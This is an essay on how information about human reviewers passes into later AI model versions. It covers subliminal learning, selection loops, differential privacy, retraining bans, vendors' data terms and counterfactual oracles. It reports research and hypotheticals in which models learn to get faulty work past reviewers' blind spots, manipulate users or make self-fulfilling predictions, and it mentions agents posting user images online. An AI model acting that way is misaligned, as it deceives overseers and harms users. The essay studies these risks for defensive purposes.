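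$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so changing one record can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. Suppose someone thinks an engineer is equally likely to have picked design A or design B. Even if they know every other record and study the trained weights, they can be at most 52.5 per cent sure of either. The limit applies however much computing power they have, so a better future model can't get around it.

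It matters what counts as one record. If the circuit firm treats each task as a record, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ protects a single task. But each engineer contributes 50 tasks. Changing all of them means changing 50 records, and each change can multiply the probability of a result by $e^{0.1}$. The combined factor is

$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{50} = e^{5} \approx 148$$

so the guarantee for the engineer is only $\varepsilon = 5$.

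| What the guarantee covers | $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in probability | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.1 | 1.105 times | 52.5% |
| One engineer's 50 tasks | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

These are worst cases, and the weights may reveal very little about an engineer whose picks depend mostly on the circuits. But with $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty. By the same calculation, the firm would need $\varepsilon = 0.002$ for each task to guarantee $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each engineer, and that requires far more noise.

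The limits also add up over successive versions. If the firm trains each version on 50 new tasks per engineer, each engineer's total is $\varepsilon = 10$ after two versions and 15 after three. If a company released a version every five hours, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per user for each version, someone who contributed to all 144 versions released in 30 days would have a total of 14.4. More careful calculations can give a lower total if the company accepts a small probability that the limit fails.

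A shared memory that stores people's words exactly doesn't satisfy the definition of differential privacy for any value of $\varepsilon$. If only one engineer could have written an entry, it has zero probability of appearing without that engineer's data.

Even strong differential privacy allows a system to learn what people have in common. Suppose a firm wants to know how many of its 200 engineers have approved a design that overheats. Each engineer can change the count by at most one, so the firm can guarantee $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each of them by adding Laplace noise, a standard kind of random error, with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, or 10. If the true count is 150, the published figure will typically be around 140 to 160. A reader learns almost nothing from it about whether a particular engineer approved the design, but can see that most of them did.

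With this guarantee, the published result can contain at most 0.14 bits about one engineer's record beyond what the other records reveal. For all 200 engineers together, the limit is 200 times as high, or 29 bits. That is enough to include a yes-or-no fact about a shared blind spot, which takes only one bit.

This is the intended outcome for privacy, since the firm learns about the group without exposing individuals. It does little to address Kumar and Garrabrant's concern, because a solver that has learned what most engineers overlook can get a faulty design past almost any of them. The firm could hide the shared habit as well by lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 per engineer, but the noise would then average 200, equal to the number of engineers, and the count would be useless.

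## How does knowledge of people pass from one model version to the next without user logs?

The circuit firm could delete every log of its engineers' picks, and the second version of the solver could still reflect their tastes. The engineers may publish the designs they like, and the next version may train on them. The firm may have the old version write training material for the new one. Or it may train several candidates and release the one the engineers approve most often. In each case, people's reactions can shape the starting state $S$ of later episodes without any log of those reactions entering the training data.

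### Training on what people publish

Text that one model writes often ends up in the training data of its successors. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data from after the release of GPT-3, when people were already sharing text they had produced with it. People are more likely to share answers that worked, so their choices filter what reaches the web.

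The researchers simulated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), directing robots on Mars (Rovers) and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). Each generation went through four steps:

1. The current version attempts all 1,000 tasks.
2. A program checks the answers and discards the failures.
3. The researchers add the successes to those of earlier versions and keep only the shortest plan for each task.
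4. They fine-tune the current version on this collection to produce the next one.

After five generations, the model solved 154 Blocksworld tasks instead of 52, an increase of 196 per cent. The number of solved tasks rose by 401 per cent in Rovers and 196 per cent in Sokoban. When the researchers skipped the check and trained on failures too, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, despite having about eleven times as many training examples. Every generation faced the same 1,000 tasks, so some of the gain may come from remembering earlier solutions. But later generations also solved harder tasks. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

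Corrêa and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model produces $N$ outputs, and output $y$ for task $x$ earns a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 if someone keeps it and 0 if not. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

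where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y_i$ for task $x_i$. Discarded outputs have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the sum. If people keep $N_+$ outputs, what remains is $N_+/N$ times the ordinary fine-tuning update on those outputs. The two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction. If people publish 100 of 1,000 outputs, training on those 100 has the same direction as reinforcement learning that pays one point for each publication. A second proof extends the result to training data that includes outputs from earlier versions.

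Nobody has to write this reward down or even know what it is. In the experiment it was correctness, because a program selected the results. When people select, the reward is whatever leads them to publish. If the firm's engineers tend to publish tidy-looking designs, they reward tidiness, even in designs that overheat. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such implicit rewards are hard to understand and could work against a model's safety training.

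A mild preference can grow strong in this way. Suppose half of version 1's designs are spacious and half are crowded, and the engineers publish 60 per cent of the spacious ones and 40 per cent of the crowded ones. If version 2 trains only on the published designs and reproduces their mix, 60 per cent of its designs will be spacious. If this process repeats, the odds of a spacious design grow by half with each version, and the share of spacious designs reaches 69 per cent in version 3 and 88 per cent in version 6.

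Image generators can drift in the same way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model trained repeatedly on selected images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of its ten types of image. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed such loops mathematically, including how the outputs affect what users like. They found that training only on selected outputs amplifies early biases until one kind of output dominates, but that adding enough reference data from outside the loop produces a single stable mix, whatever the starting point.

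The firm could produce reference designs with a simulator. If these were split equally between spacious and crowded boards and made up half of each version's training data, the share of spacious designs in the example would settle at about 59 per cent. The engineers' preference would still influence the solver, but that influence would stop growing.

### Training on an old version's text

A preference can also pass between versions when nobody selects the outputs. Suppose version 1 learned from the engineers' picks, and the firm then deleted the picks and had version 1 write example designs to train version 2. If version 1 favours spacious boards, many of its examples will be spacious, and version 2 can learn the preference from them. Research on "subliminal learning" shows that version 2 may still learn the preference even if the firm tries to remove every sign of the engineers' tastes from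 the examples.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In the experiment, as explained in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although it never received the instruction about owls.

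Part of the explanation is that a teacher's preference changes how often it writes particular numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. Students of the small Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and students of the OLMo models 5 to 36 per cent. Circuit designs also contain many numbers, and the component values would remain even if the firm stripped all comments from version 1's examples.

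In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer required the student to start from the same base model as the teacher or from one that behaved very similarly. Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between models that differed more. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
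|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initial weights nor order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest effects between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student models worse at language. A firm that builds version 2 from the same base model as version 1 is the most exposed.

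A different base model offers less protection if the student writes a text and learns from the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of this transfer was fairly overt, since the effect fell sharply when they kept animal names out of a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely words.

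The training method also matters, but researchers disagree about how. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues agree that LoRA makes a large difference. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. But they conclude that full training can still produce the effect, given far more data. Tang and colleagues also produced it with full training in a small model. Companies train on much larger datasets than these experiments used, so full training may not prevent the effect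 in their models.

Feng and colleagues found that penalties that keep a student's weights close to their original values strengthened the effect, though they might seem a natural safeguard against it. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to reproduce its numbers.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. One student trained with its usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with that prompt. Without the prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before training. If the firm tested version 2 with a different system prompt from the one used in training, it could easily miss an inherited preference.

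Skills can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters. A student from a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.5 per cent.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only become more likely to mention owls. Similarly, a new version at the firm may mention heat more often than its predecessor without knowing that the engineers overlook it.

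### Whether traits fade or grow over generations

Most of these experiments stop after one student, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, a filter removed any that contained words, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the rest. Each student then wrote the numbers for the next.

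When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students did so in 55.6 per cent of their answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The unmodified model never did so in 300 answers. After the first generation, each generation's rate was about nine-tenths of the previous generation's. These cases were favourable because the researchers had chosen two of the three teachers for producing output that mostly passed the filter. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly text, so the filter left little to train on and the trait died out.

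A trait can survive in a model that doesn't show it. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But their activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. The researchers measured this shift in the tenth-generation students and added it to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt.

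Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow when the training text shows them openly. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained a series of new models, each on the previous model's output. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When the models wrote documents rather than answers to questions, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in the training data could also stop a trait from growing. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. Models whose traits grew usually became incoherent, and some eventually wrote little except emojis.

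The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, to imitate users who prefer the newest model. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights, and the models often remained fairly coherent. The growth almost always disappeared if training restarted from the original model each round.

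These results fit the example of the spacious boards. Copying an old version's designs passes on its preferences with some loss, but the share of spacious boards grows if people keep choosing spacious ones. Restarting each version from the original weights, as Roe and colleagues recommend, removes what has built up in the weights. It doesn't remove a preference from published designs, so the firm would also have to control what the new version trains on.

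Copying probably preserves shared habits better than individual ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models on their own text for ten generations and found that rare forms disappeared before common ones. If designs behave like language, a habit shared by most of the 200 engineers could last much longer than one engineer's quirk, which would soon vanish. In the same study, the systematic link between form and meaning survived when the researchers kept the 70 per cent of passages that scored best on comprehension tasks, but not when they kept a random 70 per cent.

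### Choosing which version to keep

A firm that trains without any data about people still has to choose which model to release. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), developers typically finish with several variants of a new model, and a clear lead on a leaderboard based on people's votes can strongly influence which one they release. When it does, the released model's weights depend on what people like, even if training used nobody's reactions.

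An outer loop is a process that compares finished runs or versions and selects which to keep, copy or train on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what an outer loop does to short-sighted learners. A system that predicts what people will click can improve its results by predicting better or by changing people so they are easier to predict. Designers can try to prevent this manipulation by training the system to maximize only its immediate reward, because the reward from changing people comes later.

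Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward.

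Part of the explanation is that a learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that never does averages −0.5. If a few learners cooperate by chance, the outer loop can copy them without any learner having to look ahead. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection. A second test, in which a poor prediction now made later predictions easier, had similar results.

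Short-sightedness can also fail without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience, led to persistent cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, though only under specially chosen starting conditions. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so it was often cooperating again when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice in one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the learner that made it. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in both tests. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

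Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where 20 systems recommended news articles to ten types of user. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. When an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers think it works poorly here because the groups of users become less alike, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another. The circuit firm might have the same problem if it rotated candidate solvers among engineers with different tastes.

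In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that when a company chooses which recommender to deploy, it also chooses, in effect, how its users will change. They propose estimating those changes in advance with a model trained on users' past behaviour. The circuit firm could do something similar, but it would have to build a model of its engineers, which is the kind of model it wants to keep away from the solver.

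### Whether knowledge of people passes on too

None of these experiments measured knowledge of people. Corrêa and colleagues measured planning skill and used a program in place of users. The subliminal learning experiments measured traits such as a fondness for owls, along with a few skills. Krueger and colleagues measured whether learners acted on an incentive, using simulated users. The experiments show that selection and imitation can change a later model without user logs. But nobody has shown that a later version would learn what a particular group of reviewers overlooks, or use that knowledge to get faulty work approved.

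There is also reason to doubt that such specific knowledge passes on subliminally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that a student mostly learns a single direction in the model's activations, and that a trait fails to pass on if the model represents it only weakly. Language models have a clear concept of an owl, and probably of flattery, but they may have no comparable concept of the faults that one firm's engineers miss.

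Research on distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's outputs, comes closer to testing knowledge of people because it examines specific records. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students learned memorised facts from their teacher's probabilities, even though the researchers had kept those facts out of the students' own training data. This was a proof of concept that included only one large language model, with synthetic data. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student can reveal whether a given record was in its teacher's private training data, although the risk varies with the method.

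According to *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), distilled models memorised less than half as much training data as models trained on it in the ordinary way. Hard distillation, which uses the teacher's chosen outputs, passed on 2.7 times as many examples specific to the teacher as soft distillation, which uses its probabilities. If version 1 had memorised an engineer's forum post, version 2 might therefore inherit it. A blind spot that shows up only across thousands of picks is a different kind of information, and these studies didn't test for it.

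A direct test would need two groups of reviewers, one that tends to miss overheating, say, and another that tends to miss electrical noise. Researchers would train a new solver on each group's published designs, using the same base model and the same tasks, then have both groups review both solvers' work. If each solver's faulty designs got past its own group more often than past the other, knowledge of those reviewers would have passed into the weights. If both solvers' faulty designs got past both groups equally often, the solvers would more likely have learned something general about what looks good. No published study seems to have done this.

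### How much selection can tell a new version

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant think the pressure from an outer loop is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because such a system can aim for approval on every task. They give no figures, but a rough calculation is possible for the circuit firm.

The engineers' 10,000 picks during one version's service carry at most 30,000 bits, at three bits each. If the engineers publish every design they pick and version 2 trains on all of them, version 2 can learn at most that much about anything from their selection. The limit doesn't cover what version 2 can learn from the specifications themselves.

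Most of this information would probably be about circuits. Suppose each circuit has one best design among the eight, and that design is equally likely to be in any position on the list. The engineers pick it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other seven. Each pick then carries 2.25 bits about which design is best. That leaves 0.75 bits for the engineers' tastes, their blind spots and chance, or at most 7,500 bits over all 10,000 picks, which is still more than enough to convey a blind spot the engineers share.

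If the firm instead uses the engineers' approval only to choose among ten finished candidates for version 2, the choice carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. That is about 1/9,000 of the limit for training on published picks, which supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that outer loops are weaker.

A few bits can still cause harm if they all concern approval. Suppose again that half of each candidate's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. One candidate's bad designs happen to look better, so the engineers approve 30 per cent of them. Its overall approval rate is 60 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the others, so the firm releases it if the trial is large enough to detect the difference. The probability that an approved design is good then drops from 82 to 75 per cent. The winning candidate need not contain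 any model of the engineers, because the firm used their approvals to select it.

Frequent releases make the outer loop stronger, as Krueger and colleagues' results suggest. If the firm chose among ten candidates every five hours, its choices could carry about 110 bits of information a week. It could avoid most of this by ranking the candidates with a simulator and letting the engineers only accept or reject the top-ranked one. Each decision would then carry at most one bit. But if the firm kept submitting new candidates until the engineers accepted one, it would again be selecting for their approval.

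## What does a ban on retraining close?

Even if the circuit firm resets its solver after every episode, what its engineers revealed can still reach later versions, because each new version may train on records from the previous one. A retraining ban forbids using deployment data to change the weights of this version or a later one. But a promise not to train on user data can mean at least five things. The table starts with the loosest rule, and each row adds a restriction to those above it.

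| The ban also covers | What this stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Users' text | Training on specifications and comments | Picks, ratings and lessons drawn from the text |
| Signals derived from use | Rewards for designs that people pick or keep | Choosing between finished versions by how users react |
| Choosing between versions | An outer loop driven by users | Designs that the engineers publish |
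| Published outputs | Training on what people chose to share | Material that an old version writes for a new one |
| Text from earlier versions | Inheritance through a model's examples | Whatever was in the weights before the ban |

### From users' text to the model's own

Suppose the firm bans training on anything its engineers type. It can no longer learn from a comment such as "too cramped, try again", but it can still record that an engineer picked the third of eight designs. The solver made the designs, and the pick is just a number. The training data would contain none of the engineers' words, but the 10,000 picks could carry up to 30,000 bits of information.

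A ban that covers only users' words would also allow training on text that other people write in response. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read some chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models.

A company can extract knowledge of people from conversations and then discard the conversations. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes the internal instructions of Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, but agents are instructed to "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Some lessons are about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly between machines. A lesson about when nudges are persuasive contains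 no user's text, but it is the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant would want to keep from a solver.

Extending the ban to picks, ratings and accepted edits closes the most direct way for a model to learn what people approve of. The firm could still deploy two finished versions and keep the one whose designs the engineers prefer. That choice carries at most one bit of information, though it may be entirely about what the engineers approve of.

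A rule that mentioned only training would still allow companies to use people's data in other ways. When API customers choose to share data, OpenAI uses it for training, but also to measure model quality and inform future evaluations. Google's listed uses of Gemini chats include producing metrics about how people use the service and learning which model should handle which request.

A ban on using deployment data to choose between versions would still let the firm ask 20 engineers to try the candidates before release. The results may not count as deployment data, because the candidates are not yet in service, but the firm would still be choosing which weights to release based on the engineers' approval. The ban would therefore have to cover trials too. It should also make an exception for emergencies, so that the firm can withdraw a version that engineers report as dangerous. If the firm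 decides in advance which older version it would go back to, a withdrawal adds at most one bit of information from the engineers' reports to the choice of version.

Published outputs are harder to keep out of training data. Meta continuously adds training data from public posts on its own products, other public sources, people's interactions with its AI features, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Whole conversations can also reach the public web. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, until a public backlash, OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, and that Amazon did the same with chats from its Nova assistant, without the user's name.

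To enforce a ban on retraining with published outputs, a company would have to recognise its own model's work on the web, even after people had edited it. It could avoid the problem by using only text from before its first model's release, but that text gets more out of date every year. The ban also wouldn't cover what people write about the outputs. An engineer's blog post on why one of the solver's layouts is elegant would reveal the engineer's taste even if it didn't include the layout.

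The strictest of the five rules stops an old version from writing training material for a new one, and it is the only one that deals with subliminal learning. Since a preference can pass through numbers alone, the rule has to cover labels and scores as well as prose. Meta, for example, uses synthetic data to add labels to existing data. If the firm's old solver marked 10,000 generated designs as good or bad, those marks could carry up to 10,000 bits of information, some of it about the tastes the solver had absorbed from the engineers.

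### What companies' terms allow in late 2026

King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova interface about using interactions to improve Amazon's AI models.

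The later terms of four of these companies follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by training on conversations unless the user opts out. Google's relevant setting, Keep Activity, is on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which is based on Google's help pages as of 8 November. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that Muse also allows training by default but lets users turn it off, and that some of Muse's privacy protections don't extend to Meta AI in Facebook or Instagram. PolitiFact found no way for people who use the chatbot there or post publicly to opt out.

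Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new arrangement as a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as training by default. They report that Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

| Company | Training on consumer chats by default | What the company may still use after an opt-out |
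|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The whole of any conversation in which the user rates a reply |
| Anthropic | Yes, according to King and colleagues | Material sent as feedback, and conversations flagged for safety review |
| Google | Yes, for adults | Feedback with the last 24 hours of chats, and anonymised data made from chats |
| Meta | Yes | Public posts |

None of these defaults amounts to even the loosest ban in the first table, but business customers get something closer to one. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services, including Claude for Work and the API, and Google has separate terms for work and school accounts. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default while consumers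 have to ask for it or can't get it at all.

If the circuit firm bought its solver from OpenAI on business terms, its specifications would therefore stay out of OpenAI's training by default. But those terms bind only OpenAI, so the firm could still fine-tune a model on its own engineers' picks. If the engineers posted their favourite designs online, any developer that uses public web pages as training data could also train on them.

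### Why an opt-out is weaker than a ban

The exceptions for feedback are a small privacy concern, since they apply only when the user clicks something. They are much more serious where a solver is concerned, because a thumbs-up records what a person approves of. An engineer who opted out but kept rating designs would still be providing their judgements, even though their routine conversations were withheld.

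A few ratings can also make a lot of text available for training. Suppose an engineer with a personal account does five tasks a day for ten days, each in its own conversation, and rates one design at the end of each day. Under OpenAI's terms, the ten ratings make ten conversations available for training. Under Google's, each rating can include the previous 24 hours of chats, so the ten ratings could make all 50 conversations available.

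Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds an exception that applies without the user clicking anything. Anthropic may use conversations its systems flag for safety review to improve its detection of rule violations, including by training models for its safeguards team. A circuit specification would rarely be flagged, and a model that detects misuse is separate from the solver. Still, a firm that wanted a complete ban would have to say whether the ban also covers the solver's monitors, particularly if a monitor is used to help select training examples for the next solver.

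Opting out of training usually covers only part of what a person does. OpenAI's general opt-out applies to new conversations. It doesn't change a separate setting in Codex, the company's coding agent, that controls training on a user's full working environment. Google's settings don't control whether the company turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Anonymisation may be enough for someone worried about exposure, but it doesn't stop a model from learning a habit that many people share.

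Opting out achieves little if similar colleagues stay in, as the "4u7" example showed. Colleagues can also reveal facts about a person directly, by pasting in an email or describing a disagreement. PolitiFact notes that Meta may train on information about people who have no Meta account if it appears in someone else's public post. A ban covers everyone's records, so no one's protection depends on what other people choose.

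An opt-out can still matter to the person who uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The agents had sent the images from the company's internal training and testing systems. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that all the images came from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI got the sites to remove most of the images but was still trying to get the rest taken down.

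### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

Training on a record adjusts the model's weights, and deleting the record later leaves those weights unchanged. King and colleagues point out that a company may therefore keep using data it no longer holds. Users can ask Anthropic to delete their personal data, but the company warns that these rights are limited and that requests involving its training data are complex to act on.

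A new ban has the same limitation. Suppose the firm trained version 2 on the engineers' picks and then adopted all five rules. It makes version 3 by training version 2 further on simulated circuits that have nothing to do with the engineers. Since nothing new about them enters, version 3 can't know more about them than version 2 did:

$$I(H; S_3) \le I(H; S_2)$$

The ban stops the total from growing but doesn't reduce it. Further training may overwrite some of the old information, but the firm can't rely on that. To remove the old information, the firm would have to go back to weights from before the first pick and train again from there.

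Machine unlearning tries to avoid starting over. Its aim is a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on the record in question. If $D$ is the training data, $r$ the record and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the goal is

$$U(\theta, r) \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{r\})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. Retraining without the record achieves this by definition, at full cost. A cheaper exact method divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. For example, the firm could put its engineers into 20 groups of ten, train 20 small models and combine their answers. If one engineer withdrew, the firm would retrain one model on the remaining 450 picks in that group instead of retraining everything on 9,950. The drawback is that each model learns from only 500 picks to begin with, which is hard to accept for a large language model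 that needs most of its data to become competent.

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted information. They take much less computation, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped showing it. A little further training on related material has often brought back information that these methods seemed to have removed. A model can retain a trait it no longer displays, as in Vo and colleagues' owl experiments.

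Even perfect unlearning would do little for the circuit firm if it removed one engineer's picks at a time. It would produce the model the firm would have had if that engineer had opted out from the start. That model would keep any blind spot the engineers share, because the solver also learned it from the other 199. To remove the blind spot, the firm would have to unlearn all 10,000 picks together, and then it might as well return to the older weights.

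Regulators can order a company to delete a trained model as well as the data used to train it. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission had by 2025 required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete both the data and the algorithms, but it had not yet taken such action against a large language model developer over privacy. If version 3 of a model had trained on designs that version 2 wrote, an order to delete version 2 would leave version 3 with whatever it had learned from them, unless the order also covered successors.

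### Learning only from answers that nobody read

The five rules restrict what kind of data a company may train on. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose restricting which episodes a system may learn from. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, and an oracle that seeks reward might write answers that manipulate its readers. They call their remedy a counterfactual oracle:

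1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read the answer. This is an "erasure".
3. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a variable that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not. The reward is

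$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

Here $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. The score counts only when the answer is erased, so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer, and the oracle has no reason to influence its readers. This assumes that the answer can't manipulate the automated system that scores it.

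Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network. When nobody read the network's prediction, a company made its normal profit. When people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 per cent of the normal figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If the normal profit was 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased unread. Its error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on the others did not, because it was still predicting the profit a company would make if nobody read the prediction.

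That error remains because the oracle doesn't learn about its readers, which also keeps it from learning to make self-fulfilling predictions. If it trained on episodes that people had read, its most accurate prediction would be one that came true once people believed it. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the same formula gives a prediction of 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The oracle would then look perfectly accurate, partly because of its effect on people.

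The circuit firm could end a random 5 per cent of its episodes, 500 out of 10,000, without showing the designs to any engineer. A simulator would score those designs, and the solver would train only on those episodes, so no engineer's pick could influence its weights. This restriction is narrower than a ban on user text, because the solver would still train on specifications and could learn who asks for what. It might also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, but that wouldn't help it get past an engineer. The firm would lose the benefit if it then used the engineers' approval to choose between several solvers trained in this way.

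The design can fail when more than one oracle answers the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against erasing one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer.

Independent oracles can cause the same problem without anticipating anything. Suppose two investment firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same company, with separate random draws and a 5 per cent chance of erasure. When one firm erases its answer, people usually still read the other's, which affects the company's profit. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. With the numbers from the experiment, and assuming that the visible answer has the same effect as before, both oracles would settle on a prediction of about 10.0, whereas a single oracle would predict 6. This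 is close to the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5, even though neither oracle ever trained on an episode in which people read its own answer.

The two firms could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both oracles stopped answering at the same time, but competitors would have to agree to it and every new oracle would have to join. Circuit design is less exposed because a simulator's score for power consumption is the same whether or not an engineer has read another solver's design. The problem would return if the firm asked how long a board will take to finish, because engineers who see an estimate may pace their work to match it.

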